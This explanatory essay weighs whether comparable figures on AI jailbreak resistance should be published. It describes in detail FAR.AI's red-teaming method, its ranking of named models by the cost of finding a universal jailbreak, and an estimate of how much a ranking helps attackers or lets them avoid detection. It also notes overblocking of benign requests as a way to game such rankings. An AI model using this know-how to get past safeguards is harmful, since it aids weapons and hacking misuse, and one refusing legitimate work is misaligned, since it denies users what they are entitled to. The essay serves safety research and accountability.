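# Should Comparable Figures on AI Safeguard Strength Be Public? Information Hazards, Competition and Accountability

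## Safeguard figures and the objections to publishing them

Companies that build large AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, use safeguards to try to keep those models from helping people do serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. They train the models to refuse certain requests, and they add measures outside the model, such as filters that screen what users type and what the model writes back, or monitors that check the model's reasoning before an answer goes out. Outside testers can now estimate how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards, and they can run the same test on several companies' models to compare them. People in the field disagree about whether to publish those results with the companies named. Attackers can read a public report too, but without one, customers, journalists and legislators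 must rely mostly on the companies' own claims.

### Jailbreaks and two ways to measure them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards exist to block. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that researchers keep finding jailbreaks and that companies can usually fix one once they learn of it. Some jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests run for FAR.AI with 72 harmful requests in each domain, so an attack had to succeed on at least 54 of them. Testers care about universal jailbreaks because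 somebody trying to build a weapon has many questions and would not need to find a new jailbreak for each one.

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get through. It can mean either the share of all attacks that worked or the share of harmful requests that one particular attack unlocked, so it needs careful reading. *Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models* (2026) objects that a success rate measures how often an attack works but not the resources it took. The other measure fills that gap by estimating the money, or the hours of expert work, needed to find a working jailbreak for a given model.

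The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester tries 1,000 candidate attacks on each of 20 harmful requests against two models. On model A, every attack succeeds on 3 requests. On model B, 980 attacks fail on every request, and the other 20 each succeed on 18. The attack success rate is 15% for model A and 1.8% for model B, so B looks much safer on that measure. But B has 20 universal jailbreaks at the 75% threshold, while A has none. Since one in 50 attacks is a universal jailbreak for B, somebody picking attacks at random, at $2 per attempt, should expect to spend about $100 to find one.

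The tester can only give a lower bound for model A. Even if 3 in every 1,000 attacks were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. The tester can therefore say that a universal jailbreak for A probably costs more than about $670 to find, but not how much more. Timm and colleagues also report a statistical lower bound for models on which they found nothing. They caution that any such price assumes an attacker who has the testers' own tools. For other attackers, the prices rank the models by difficulty, but the dollar amounts mean little on their own.

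### What makes a figure comparable

Two companies' figures are comparable when the tester used the same attacks, the same harmful requests, the same judge and the same thresholds on both models. Because there are thousands of responses to score, testers usually use another AI model as the judge, and that model makes mistakes. Timm and colleagues checked their judge against 600 responses that people had labelled. It missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses. A second tester with a more sensitive judge would report a higher attack success rate for the same model, and a reader comparing the two reports would mistake the difference in scoring for a difference in safeguards.

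Developers publish their own figures, but these mostly compare a model with its predecessor, as FAR.AI notes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Such comparisons show whether a model has improved, but not how hard it is to jailbreak or how it compares with rivals' models. For example, a developer could announce that its new model lets through half as many attacks as the last one whether the rate fell from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. The developer also picks the attacks, and if it picks the ones that beat the old model, it has had months to defend against them.

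Safeguard figures can be compared only within a single test. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on their safety practices, reproduces scores from HELM Safety, a public benchmark suite run by Stanford. xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.91 on one component, HarmBench, which measures resistance to jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 1. But Timm and colleagues, using their own attacks, found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, some of them in biology. Both results are comparable figures in the sense used here, yet a reader who knew only one would have a very different idea of the model from a reader who knew only the other.

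### What there is to disclose

Asking whether safeguard figures should be public runs together several kinds of information that differ a good deal in what they give away. From least to most revealing, a tester or developer could release:

1. An overall score, meaning one figure per model, such as a cost to jailbreak or a place in a ranking. It tells readers which safeguards held up best in the test and nothing about why.
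2. A score by domain, with separate figures for, say, biology, chemistry and hacking. A hospital or a bank can see whether a weakness concerns it, and an attacker can see which subject to try.
3. The test method: how the tester chose the requests, which families of attack it used, how the judge worked and where the thresholds lay. Other researchers need this to check the score. An attacker gets a reading list, though perhaps one available elsewhere, since FAR.AI took most of its techniques from published papers, code repositories and forums.
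4. The attack prompts, the actual text that worked. Anyone can copy them until the developer fixes the hole.
5. The design and settings of the defences, such as which filters run, in what order, and how suspicious a message must look before a filter blocks it. Normally only the developer has this. It stays useful to an attacker after any one hole has closed, because it helps in planning the next attempt.

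The order is rough, because a very detailed test method can reveal more than a single outdated prompt does. At each step, testers also choose separately whether to name the models. For example, they can publish scores by domain and call the models A, B and C.

FAR.AI published its test method and a few abridged transcripts but withheld operational details of the jailbreaks that worked. It offers an unredacted version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which sets out the early thinking of its member AI companies, similarly proposes making high-level findings public and keeping specific vulnerabilities private.

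The Forum also marks several categories, including the names of the models tested and the key findings, for which the right audience depends on the result. This complicates any scale, because an overall score may be the most useful line in the document to an attacker if the model broke in an afternoon, but almost useless if the model withstood everything.

### Information hazards

The Future of Life Institute warns in its index that companies may cite "infohazard" concerns to limit what they reveal. The word is short for "information hazard", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom classifies these hazards both by how the information spreads and by what kind of harm follows, so one disclosure can belong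 to several types.

A data hazard comes from specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Working attack prompts are the closest match among safeguard results, and a filter's exact settings would count too.

An attention hazard arises when merely pointing to a potent idea or piece of data raises the risk, even if it is already known. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a long search for the one most likely to succeed, and anyone who singles out the promising ones shortens that search. A low overall score fits this type because it directs attackers sooner to a weakness they could have found themselves.

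Bostrom describes a competitiveness hazard, the risk that a competitor gains information, grows stronger and so weakens our own position. Intellectual property hazard is a special case, in which one firm obtains another's intellectual property. The design of a developer's defences would be the obvious example of what could leak. A poor score also carries what he calls an embarrassment hazard, the risk of reputational damage when embarrassing facts come out. He notes that reputation and brand make up a large part of many firms' value.

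Some of these harms fall on the public and others only on a company, and harm to a company alone does not count against publication in the same way. Bostrom gives the example of information that lets the police arrest a criminal, which is a hazard for the criminal even though the arrest can be a good thing. A developer that loses customers because its safeguards are weak is harmed, but those who want the figures published would consider that an intended result.

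He also says that he has not tried to weigh the harms on his list against the benefits of information, which anyone would have to do before drawing a policy conclusion. He warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. A tester who published scores for five well-known models and withheld the sixth could prompt the same inference about the missing score.

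### Four arguments

This section covers three arguments against publishing comparable figures and one in favour. Each appears as premises and a conclusion, followed by the people who make it and the points it depends on.

The weakest-model argument is that publishing safeguard figures for named models makes a successful attack more likely. Some models are far easier to jailbreak than others, but an attacker does not know beforehand which ones, and finding out takes effort and risks detection. Published figures would let the attacker identify them without testing.

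The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to this position. In its brief on biology evaluations, it advises authors not to draw "undue attention to especially vulnerable models", meaning models that are good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. In one passage, the Forum would reveal a model's identity if the model is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help. In another, it would withhold the names of the models tested if the results show an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly raise the risk. The two passages conflict when a publicly available model has an easy biological jailbreak.

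Timm and colleagues warn that malicious people refused by one model could look for another. FAR.AI accepts this premise but draws the opposite conclusion about publishing. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it argues that the security of the whole field depends on the weakest model available. It published a ranking of four named models by cost to jailbreak, partly to push for improvements in the weak ones.

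The disagreement is over how much an attacker would learn from a ranking. The number of leading models is limited and trying each in turn is not hard, so a ranking might save a determined attacker very little effort. But FAR.AI's own account also describes a race, in which the attacker tries to find a vulnerable model before making enough noise for security staff to notice. A ranking spares the attacker the failed attempts that would have made that noise.

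If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that companies can usually fix a jailbreak they know about, disclosing one is dangerous only until it is fixed. The weaknesses behind a poor overall score may take much longer to fix. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested came from more than a year of work on layered defences, and a developer with weaker safeguards would be exposed for at least part of that time.

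One objection to publishing is that it would expose proprietary defences. A developer's filters and monitors cost money to build, and they work partly because outsiders do not know the details. Comparing defences in any depth reveals some of those details, so publishing the comparison would give competitors the benefit of work they did not pay for and show attackers how the defences are set up.

Here too, the nearest written statement comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which would leave private datasets, training data and purpose-built benchmarks out of public reports, partly on proprietary grounds. The Forum's brief covers these materials for training and testing a model but does not discuss the defences themselves, so applying it to them is an extension, although a natural one.

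The argument is strong against publishing the design and settings of the defences, but weak against publishing an overall score, because an outside tester can produce one without inside knowledge. FAR.AI, for example, sent its attacks through the interfaces that the companies sell to software developers. It also maintains that the methods the weaker models lack are already public and used in other companies' products. If so, only the details of how each company applies them remain secret, such as the examples it trained its filters on. The argument is moderately strong against publishing a score by domain or a full test method, since a rival could study the pattern of failures and guess at the filter behind it.

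> *The marketing argument.* A safeguard figure depends on which attacks, requests and judge the tester picked. Buyers and reporters will read it as a general verdict on safety. Companies will quote whichever comparison favours them, and some testers have products of their own to sell. Publishing these figures therefore misleads customers and rewards companies for doing well on the test rather than for making their systems hard to misuse.

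Publishers of safeguard figures may have a commercial interest in the results. An article by F5, which sells security products, compares models' capability with their security. It ranks the Chinese model GLM-5.2 fourth of 31 on capability and 24th on a security index called CASI. The ranking may be sound, but readers have reason to ask how F5 chose the test, since the company gains when customers worry about the security of their models.

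Companies can already quote public safety scores selectively. The Future of Life Institute reproduces several sets of benchmark scores for the same models. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max Preview has the highest average of the eight models scored on Stanford's HELM Safety suite. On a different collection, from the Center for AI Safety, it comes fifth of eight, with no score on one of the six tests. The collections measure partly different things, so neither result is wrong, and an advertisement could truthfully cite only the first.

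However, companies already advertise their safeguards in terms they choose, so withholding comparable figures would not end misleading claims. FAR.AI tries to prevent misreading by stating that a model is not certified secure just because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it, though buyers may not read that caveat. Publication might also lead developers to test themselves less harshly if they expect their results to appear in a league table. Bostrom cites a study of a comparable case, which found evidence that members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent once detailed transcripts of their meetings became public.

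The accountability argument for publication is that customers, legislators and regulators cannot check developers' safety claims, or hold developers to them, without comparable figures. Developers benefit from results that look good, and they control both the tests and which results are released. When reporting has been voluntary, it has been uneven.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) is the main statement of the case for reporting. Its authors work at FAR.AI, which publishes the public ranking, so FAR.AI is both an advocate and a tester on this question. The Future of Life Institute also argues that a developer that runs its own tests has reason to under-report alarming results, or to choose lenient conditions, if the alternative is a costly delay.

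### Reporting before and after mitigation

In this literature, "mitigation" means safeguards. A pre-mitigation test measures what a model can do with its safeguards removed or not yet added. A post-mitigation test measures what users, including those who attack the model, can get out of it as released. Bowen and colleagues want developers to report both because either one alone can mislead. A model may look safe only because it knows little chemistry, which leaves open whether its safeguards would contain a more knowledgeable successor. Another model may refuse reliably, but without a pre-mitigation test nobody knows how much harm it could do if someone found a jailbreak or stole it.

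*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's web summary of the proposal, includes a small demonstration with models from 2024. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge indirectly, with chemistry questions relevant to weapons but mild enough not to set off filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker would make and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reader with only the knowledge scores would have missed this difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on knowledge and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%, and both also complied less than 15% of the time. The researchers call this a proof of concept and say that the risk thresholds they applied to the results were arbitrary.

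Bowen and colleagues found no common practice in what companies had published by early 2025. OpenAI had reported tests of o1 both with and without safeguards, but neither yet for the newer model behind its Deep Research product. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without defining the term, and gave no results for the models with safeguards on. Google's Gemini 1.5 report covered only the released model. Meta said in one sentence that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious users, Alibaba reported basic tests of the released model, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. Bowen and colleagues add that methods varied between companies and that the results were often too vague to guide policy.

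The critics' proposal would legally require developers to give both sets of results to approved government bodies. The public would get a minimum, which could be as little as whether a model had crossed a danger threshold set in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members would bear the legal duty, makes a similar recommendation for public reports, which it says should give general risk levels before and after mitigation.

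Reporting had improved by 2026, though mostly among the larger American companies. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It could not independently verify the companies' claims. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI described tests on versions with the refusals reduced or removed. Google DeepMind's documents listed no such versions, but the company said it gives outside testers access with the safety filters off. The Institute found no mention of such tests for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral.

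Meta published the clearest pair of results. It judged that its Muse Spark model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons without mitigations, and that the remaining risk with mitigations was "moderate or lower". These categories come from Meta's own framework, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each use different ones, so readers cannot compare the companies' ratings to learn whose safeguards are harder to break.

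Outside testing before release has become normal at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but the testers do not control what the public learns. OpenAI lets them publish freely on tests they run after release but requires its approval for results from before release. Google writes its own summary of their findings and has the final say over it. Anthropic lets testers publish after a review in which it may redact passages. Meta has not specified its terms. None of the nine companies said it had hired independent experts to check its own dangerous-capability tests and how it interpreted them.

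California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, along with the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The provisions that the Institute quotes do not require developers to use the same test.

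## FAR.AI's public ranking of four models by cost to jailbreak

California's law lets each developer choose its own test, but an outside group can run one test on several companies' models without waiting for a legislature. On 29 July 2026, FAR.AI launched the AI Security Leaderboard, a public ranking of four leading models by cost to jailbreak. It covered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, the company Elon Musk formed by combining xAI with SpaceX. Two were cheap to jailbreak, which is close to the situation that worries people who make the weakest-model argument.

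### How FAR.AI tested the models

Timm and colleagues started with 67 known jailbreak techniques. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the other 44 modify an attack or follow it up. Attackers usually combine several techniques, and there are more than 100 million valid combinations of these 67. The team tried 1,500 combinations. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester built the other 500 by hand, favouring techniques that tend to work in practice.

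The team tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed those questions. The other half openly state a harmful purpose. A combination had to succeed on some requests of both kinds to reach the 75% threshold.

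Running every combination on every request against four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so the team filtered in three stages:

1. Each combination faced 40 requests, eight per domain. It stayed in the running for a domain if it worked on at least four of the eight.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and had to work on at least half.
3. Whatever remained faced all 72 requests and counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%.

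The filter probably discarded few effective attacks, because a combination with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

The judge is a bigger source of error because it misses nearly a quarter of real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 75% of requests would score about 58%, and an attack would have to work on about 98% to reach the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks, so even an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average and fail. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, because the judge counted ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the older Grok 4.3. But the published counts are probably too low, and a count of zero in biology is weaker evidence of strong safeguards than a count of zero elsewhere.

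Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors do not change the order of the models, since its miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were close, at 24.7% and 23.0%. Nobody could measure a miss rate for the strong models, because people read 100 randomly chosen responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both older models, and confirmed no jailbreaks after review.

FAR.AI describes the test conditions as identical, and they nearly were. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and the other three in the week of 13 July. In the first stage, it also set Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to reason less than the other two. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting worked against the two models that did best.

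### Results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built combinations | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200, if one exists |

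These counts include any combination that passed the threshold in at least one domain. The expert's results are more alarming. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert had not tailored them to any particular model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Someone with that tester's experience would need only a few tries to find a universal jailbreak for either model.

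Biology was the exception, as no combination reached the threshold there against any of the four models. The expert's universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten against Grok 4.3 to none against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

The team also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Anthropic's system blocked all of these requests before the model began to write. That is a strong defence, but a company can also achieve it by blocking too much. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Anthropic widened Fable 5's safety margin so far that it catches some clearly benign uses. FAR.AI's ranking doesn't measure overblocking, so a developer could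 improve its position by refusing more legitimate work.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the ranking. To meet it, a model must resist the listed kinds of attack well enough that no known or easily found version of them reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet it. FAR.AI describes the standard as a minimum, built from defences that competitors already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard in public procurement and use it to decide which models need the closest testing.

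### What the dollar figure means

The $58 and $278 are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and twenty variations on one trick are less useful than twenty separate tricks. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost to an attacker who tries combinations one by one, drops the unpromising ones after eight requests, confirms the rest on about a hundred and stops at the first that qualifies. They adjusted this estimate for near-duplicates.

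By that method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102, in chemistry, and $206, in cyber. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the range is $307 to $581. The $14,200 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also comes from this second method, but it is a lower bound. With 95% confidence, an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. The widely quoted gap between $58 and $14,200 therefore mixes two kinds of estimate. By the second method alone, Fable 5 and Sol cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to jailbreak as Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini. Because the bound is the same for Fable 5 and Sol, it gives no reason to rank one above the other.

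FAR.AI's launch post is less precise than its technical report. It states that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, although no attack reached the threshold in biology. It also puts the cost for Grok in cyber at $24, while the second method gives $206. The $24 is probably an average of the first kind, but readers of the post could not know that. The post is a fair example, from the publisher itself, for people who worry about how journalists and buyers will read such figures.

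All of these prices leave out the time and skill needed to build a toolkit like FAR.AI's. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures expert time instead. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking some models took ten minutes at first and seven hours six months later. The two measures can give different results, because a cheap automated search may suit an attacker who has software but no experience, while an expert may need hardly any computing.

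The price also doesn't reflect how useful the answers are to an attacker. FAR.AI's judge checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but nobody checked whether it was correct or would have helped anyone do harm. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the difference between the models is too large for it to change the comparison. They also cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models noticeably worse at their tasks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a draft Frontier Model Forum framework that rates jailbreaks for hacking on four separate scales: how much capability they add beyond other available tools, how many kinds of attack they cover, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. FAR.AI's dollar figure mainly measures how easy a jailbreak is to find.

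A result of "none found" does not prove that a model can't be jailbroken. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues say these can work especially well against the strongest models but cost much more to run. Before FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, Amazon had found a way around some of the model's cyber safeguards, though Techzine agrees with Anthropic that the bypass was minor. According to Davies, every system tested by December 2025 had eventually been jailbroken.

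### What FAR.AI withheld

The public report shows which model is weakest and in which subject, but not how to exploit it. Its two sample transcripts, one from Gemini 3.1 Pro on chemistry and one from Grok 4.5 on hacking, include the request and part of the answer but leave out the jailbreak. The charts of which techniques raised success rates most identify the techniques by number instead of name.

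Before publication, FAR.AI sent the developers an unredacted version so that they could correct factual errors and improve their security. It also privately sent the full transcripts to the developers of the two weak models. Timm and colleagues do not say how long the developers had before publication, or report that either company had fixed anything by then. SpaceXAI probably had little time, because FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July and published on 29 July. In the usual form of coordinated disclosure, by contrast, the public hears of a weakness only after a fix or a fixed waiting period.

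Officials, researchers and others whom FAR.AI considers eligible now apply for the unredacted version through a form that asks for their name, organisation and intended use. Journalists and corporate customers do not qualify, so most people who would use the ranking to choose a model cannot check which attacks it is based on. This is a simple form of tiered disclosure in which FAR.AI decides who can see which version.

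### What a ranking is worth to an attacker

The redactions conceal the jailbreaks, but the weakest-model argument concerns the models' names and the cost of jailbreaking each one, which are public. A rough calculation shows how much this information might help an attacker.

Suppose an attacker wants one universal jailbreak and doesn't care for which model. Finding one for model *i* costs c_i dollars on average, and each dollar spent on that model has the same small chance of success, 1/c_i. An attacker who has seen the ranking spends everything on the cheapest model. One who has not seen it spreads the money equally over all n models, a little at a time. Each dollar then buys 1/n of a dollar's worth of searching on each model, so the average cost of the first success is

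n ÷ (1/c_1 + 1/c_2 + … + 1/c_n).

If the two strong models in FAR.AI's ranking cost exactly $14,200 each to jailbreak, an attacker without the ranking would pay about $191, the harmonic mean of the four costs (4 / (1/58 + 1/278 + 2/14,200)). With the ranking, the attacker pays $58 and saves about $133.

There is a limit to this saving. The sum in the formula always includes the cheapest model's own term, so it can't be smaller than 1 divided by the lowest cost. The attacker without a ranking therefore pays at most n times the lowest cost, and a ranking of four models can cut the cost by a factor of four at most. This one cuts it by 3.3. The factor grows with the number of models if only one is weak, and it disappears if all are equally strong:

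| Invented case | Average cost without the ranking | Average cost with it | Factor saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models at FAR.AI's prices | $191 | $58 | 3.3 |
| Twenty models, one at $58 and the rest at $14,200 | $1,076 | $58 | 18.6 |
| Grok improved to Gemini's level | $545 | $278 | 2.0 |
| Grok and Gemini both improved to $14,200 | $14,200 | $14,200 | 1 |

In the last case the ranking no longer helps an attacker, and a jailbreak costs 245 times what it did on the day of publication. Much smaller improvements would make up for the harm. Before publication, an attacker without inside knowledge paid about $191 on average. If the ranking prompts the developers to raise the cost of jailbreaking every model above that, attackers who read it will pay more than they did before. Gemini 3.1 Pro already costs more than $191 to jailbreak, so only Grok would have to improve, by a factor of about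 3.3.

Until that happens, the people who read the ranking are better off, which is the objection's strongest point. But they are not much better off in dollars, and anyone with a serious plan to build a weapon can afford $133.

The calculation assumes that an attacker without a ranking spreads money across the models. An attacker who instead picks one model at random and works on it until the jailbreak succeeds would pay about $7,200 on average, the mean of the four costs. The ranking would cut that expected cost by a factor of more than 120. So a ranking may help a careless or stubborn attacker far more than a systematic one, and the saving is not limited to a factor of n.

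Other assumptions make the ranking look more useful than it is. The formula treats every model as a fresh start, but Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised success rates on both weak models, so an attacker would learn from failures along the way. It also treats the attacker as ignorant of anything published earlier, when Grok's reputation for weak safeguards goes back years:

- In 2024 the security firm Adversa AI tested seven chatbots and ranked Grok worst by a wide margin, as reported in VentureBeat's *With little urging, Grok will detail how to make bombs*.
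- In November 2025 the HarmBench scores in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) were 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.40 for Grok 4.
- In May 2026 Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gave attack success rates of 88% for a Grok model and 73% for a Gemini model when attackers could keep trying, against at most 16% for Anthropic's.

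These tests covered older models and used other methods. But an attacker who had learned only that Grok and Gemini were the two weakest models, and split the money between them, would pay about $96. An attacker who went straight to Grok would pay $58, and reading FAR.AI's ranking would save them nothing. An attacker would also pay about $96 if FAR.AI had published only which models met its Minimal Standard, without the prices. A list of passes and failures would thus give attackers most of the saving.

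Attackers can also use models outside the ranking. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its internal parameters, and run it where no company can see the requests. Davies estimates that such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. FAR.AI itself used a jailbroken copy of one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write many of its harmful requests and the sample answers behind its scoring guides. Open-weight models have usually lagged behind the best closed ones, which gives attackers a reason to prefer Grok or Gemini. That reason may be weakening, because researchers quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) think that China's use of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States in AI capability.

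The dollar figures' main omission is the attacker's risk of getting caught. Suppose an attacker tries random combinations on all four models in turn and tests each combination on 40 requests, as FAR.AI did in its first stage. At FAR.AI's success rates, the first universal jailbreak would turn up after about 12 combinations on each model. By then the attacker would have sent roughly 500 harmful requests each to Anthropic and OpenAI without finding a universal jailbreak for either company's model. An attacker who had the ranking would send those two companies nothing and would send SpaceXAI about 630 requests instead of 500.

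How much this matters depends on what the companies do with suspicious requests. If they only close accounts, the attacker loses little, since a ban by Anthropic does not affect an account with SpaceXAI. But if Anthropic and OpenAI each had an even chance of identifying an attacker and alerting the police, they would together stop three in four attackers without a ranking and none with it. Nobody outside the companies knows the real odds. If they are anywhere near that high, the ranking is worth much more than $133 to an attacker, and the main harm of publishing it is that attackers can avoid the companies most likely to notice them.

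An attacker seeking help with biology gains nothing from the ranking, because all four models have the same lower bound on jailbreak cost in that domain. In chemistry, the gain is similar to the overall gain. At the second method's prices, an attacker would pay about $303 without the ranking and $102 with it.

### How people who misuse models choose them

There is a little evidence on whether attackers spread their efforts across models or stick to one. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, studied how Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, uses AI. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, and that the group used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Both of its factions had set up AI units. ISIS has reportedly offered training in jailbreaking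 since 2023, and its trainees included Boko Haram commanders.

A group that wanted help with explosives was already using at least six services. They included the chatbots of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models held up in FAR.AI's test, and those of Google and xAI, whose models did not. This looks more like an attacker who spreads the effort across services than one who sticks to a favourite. Juelich wants companies and governments to test safeguards against "trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back", as quoted in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. If members share their methods, the group has to find a weak model only once, so a ranking saves it one search however many people benefit. Switching accounts also suggests that bans inconvenienced the group but didn't stop it.

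However, the evidence is dated. Juelich's report came out on 10 July 2026 (ASIS International, *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*) and draws on interviews from 2025 and 2026 (Washington Examiner, *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026), but the people she interviewed had last been involved with the groups in 2024 (ADF Magazine). They used chatbots with weaker safeguards than today's, and they could not have reacted to a ranking that did not exist. We also can't tell from a list of the services they used why they chose them. They may have tried each one until it refused, or used whatever was on their phones.

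Lone attackers may behave differently. Timm and colleagues cite the soldier who used AI to plan blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, and a Florida lawsuit that claims ChatGPT helped mass shooters. Neither is evidence that anyone compared models. If such people mostly use the chatbot they already have, a ranking could in theory help them a great deal, since they resemble the stubborn attacker who saves a factor of 120. But they are also the least likely to read one.

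Companies' threat reports do not settle whether published safeguard scores influence which models attackers choose. In a conversation summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, mentions that Google detected and disrupted an attacker who had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Timm and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on an espionage campaign that relied on AI. A company can describe what someone did on its own service, but it usually can't see which other models that person tried first. No known threat report describes an attacker picking a model because of a published safeguard score.

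### After publication

Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said that FAR.AI's report was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He added that Google constantly works to improve its safeguards. The point about severity is fair, since FAR.AI did not measure how much harm the answers could do, but it does not explain why the same attacks failed on two other companies' models. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the findings reflected the company's sustained investment in safeguards. SpaceXAI and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, and SpaceXAI does not appear to have replied since.

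It is not known whether the ranking led either company to strengthen its safeguards. FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but no result for a newer Grok or Gemini model has turned up. Later figures from other testers measure different things. Grok 4.7 came third in the security firm F5 Labs' ranking, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which might mean that Grok has improved or only that F5's test is easier for it. The AI safety company Gray Swan found Google's Gemini 4 models the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in material an AI agent reads, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. That is a different problem from a user asking for help with a weapon. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure.

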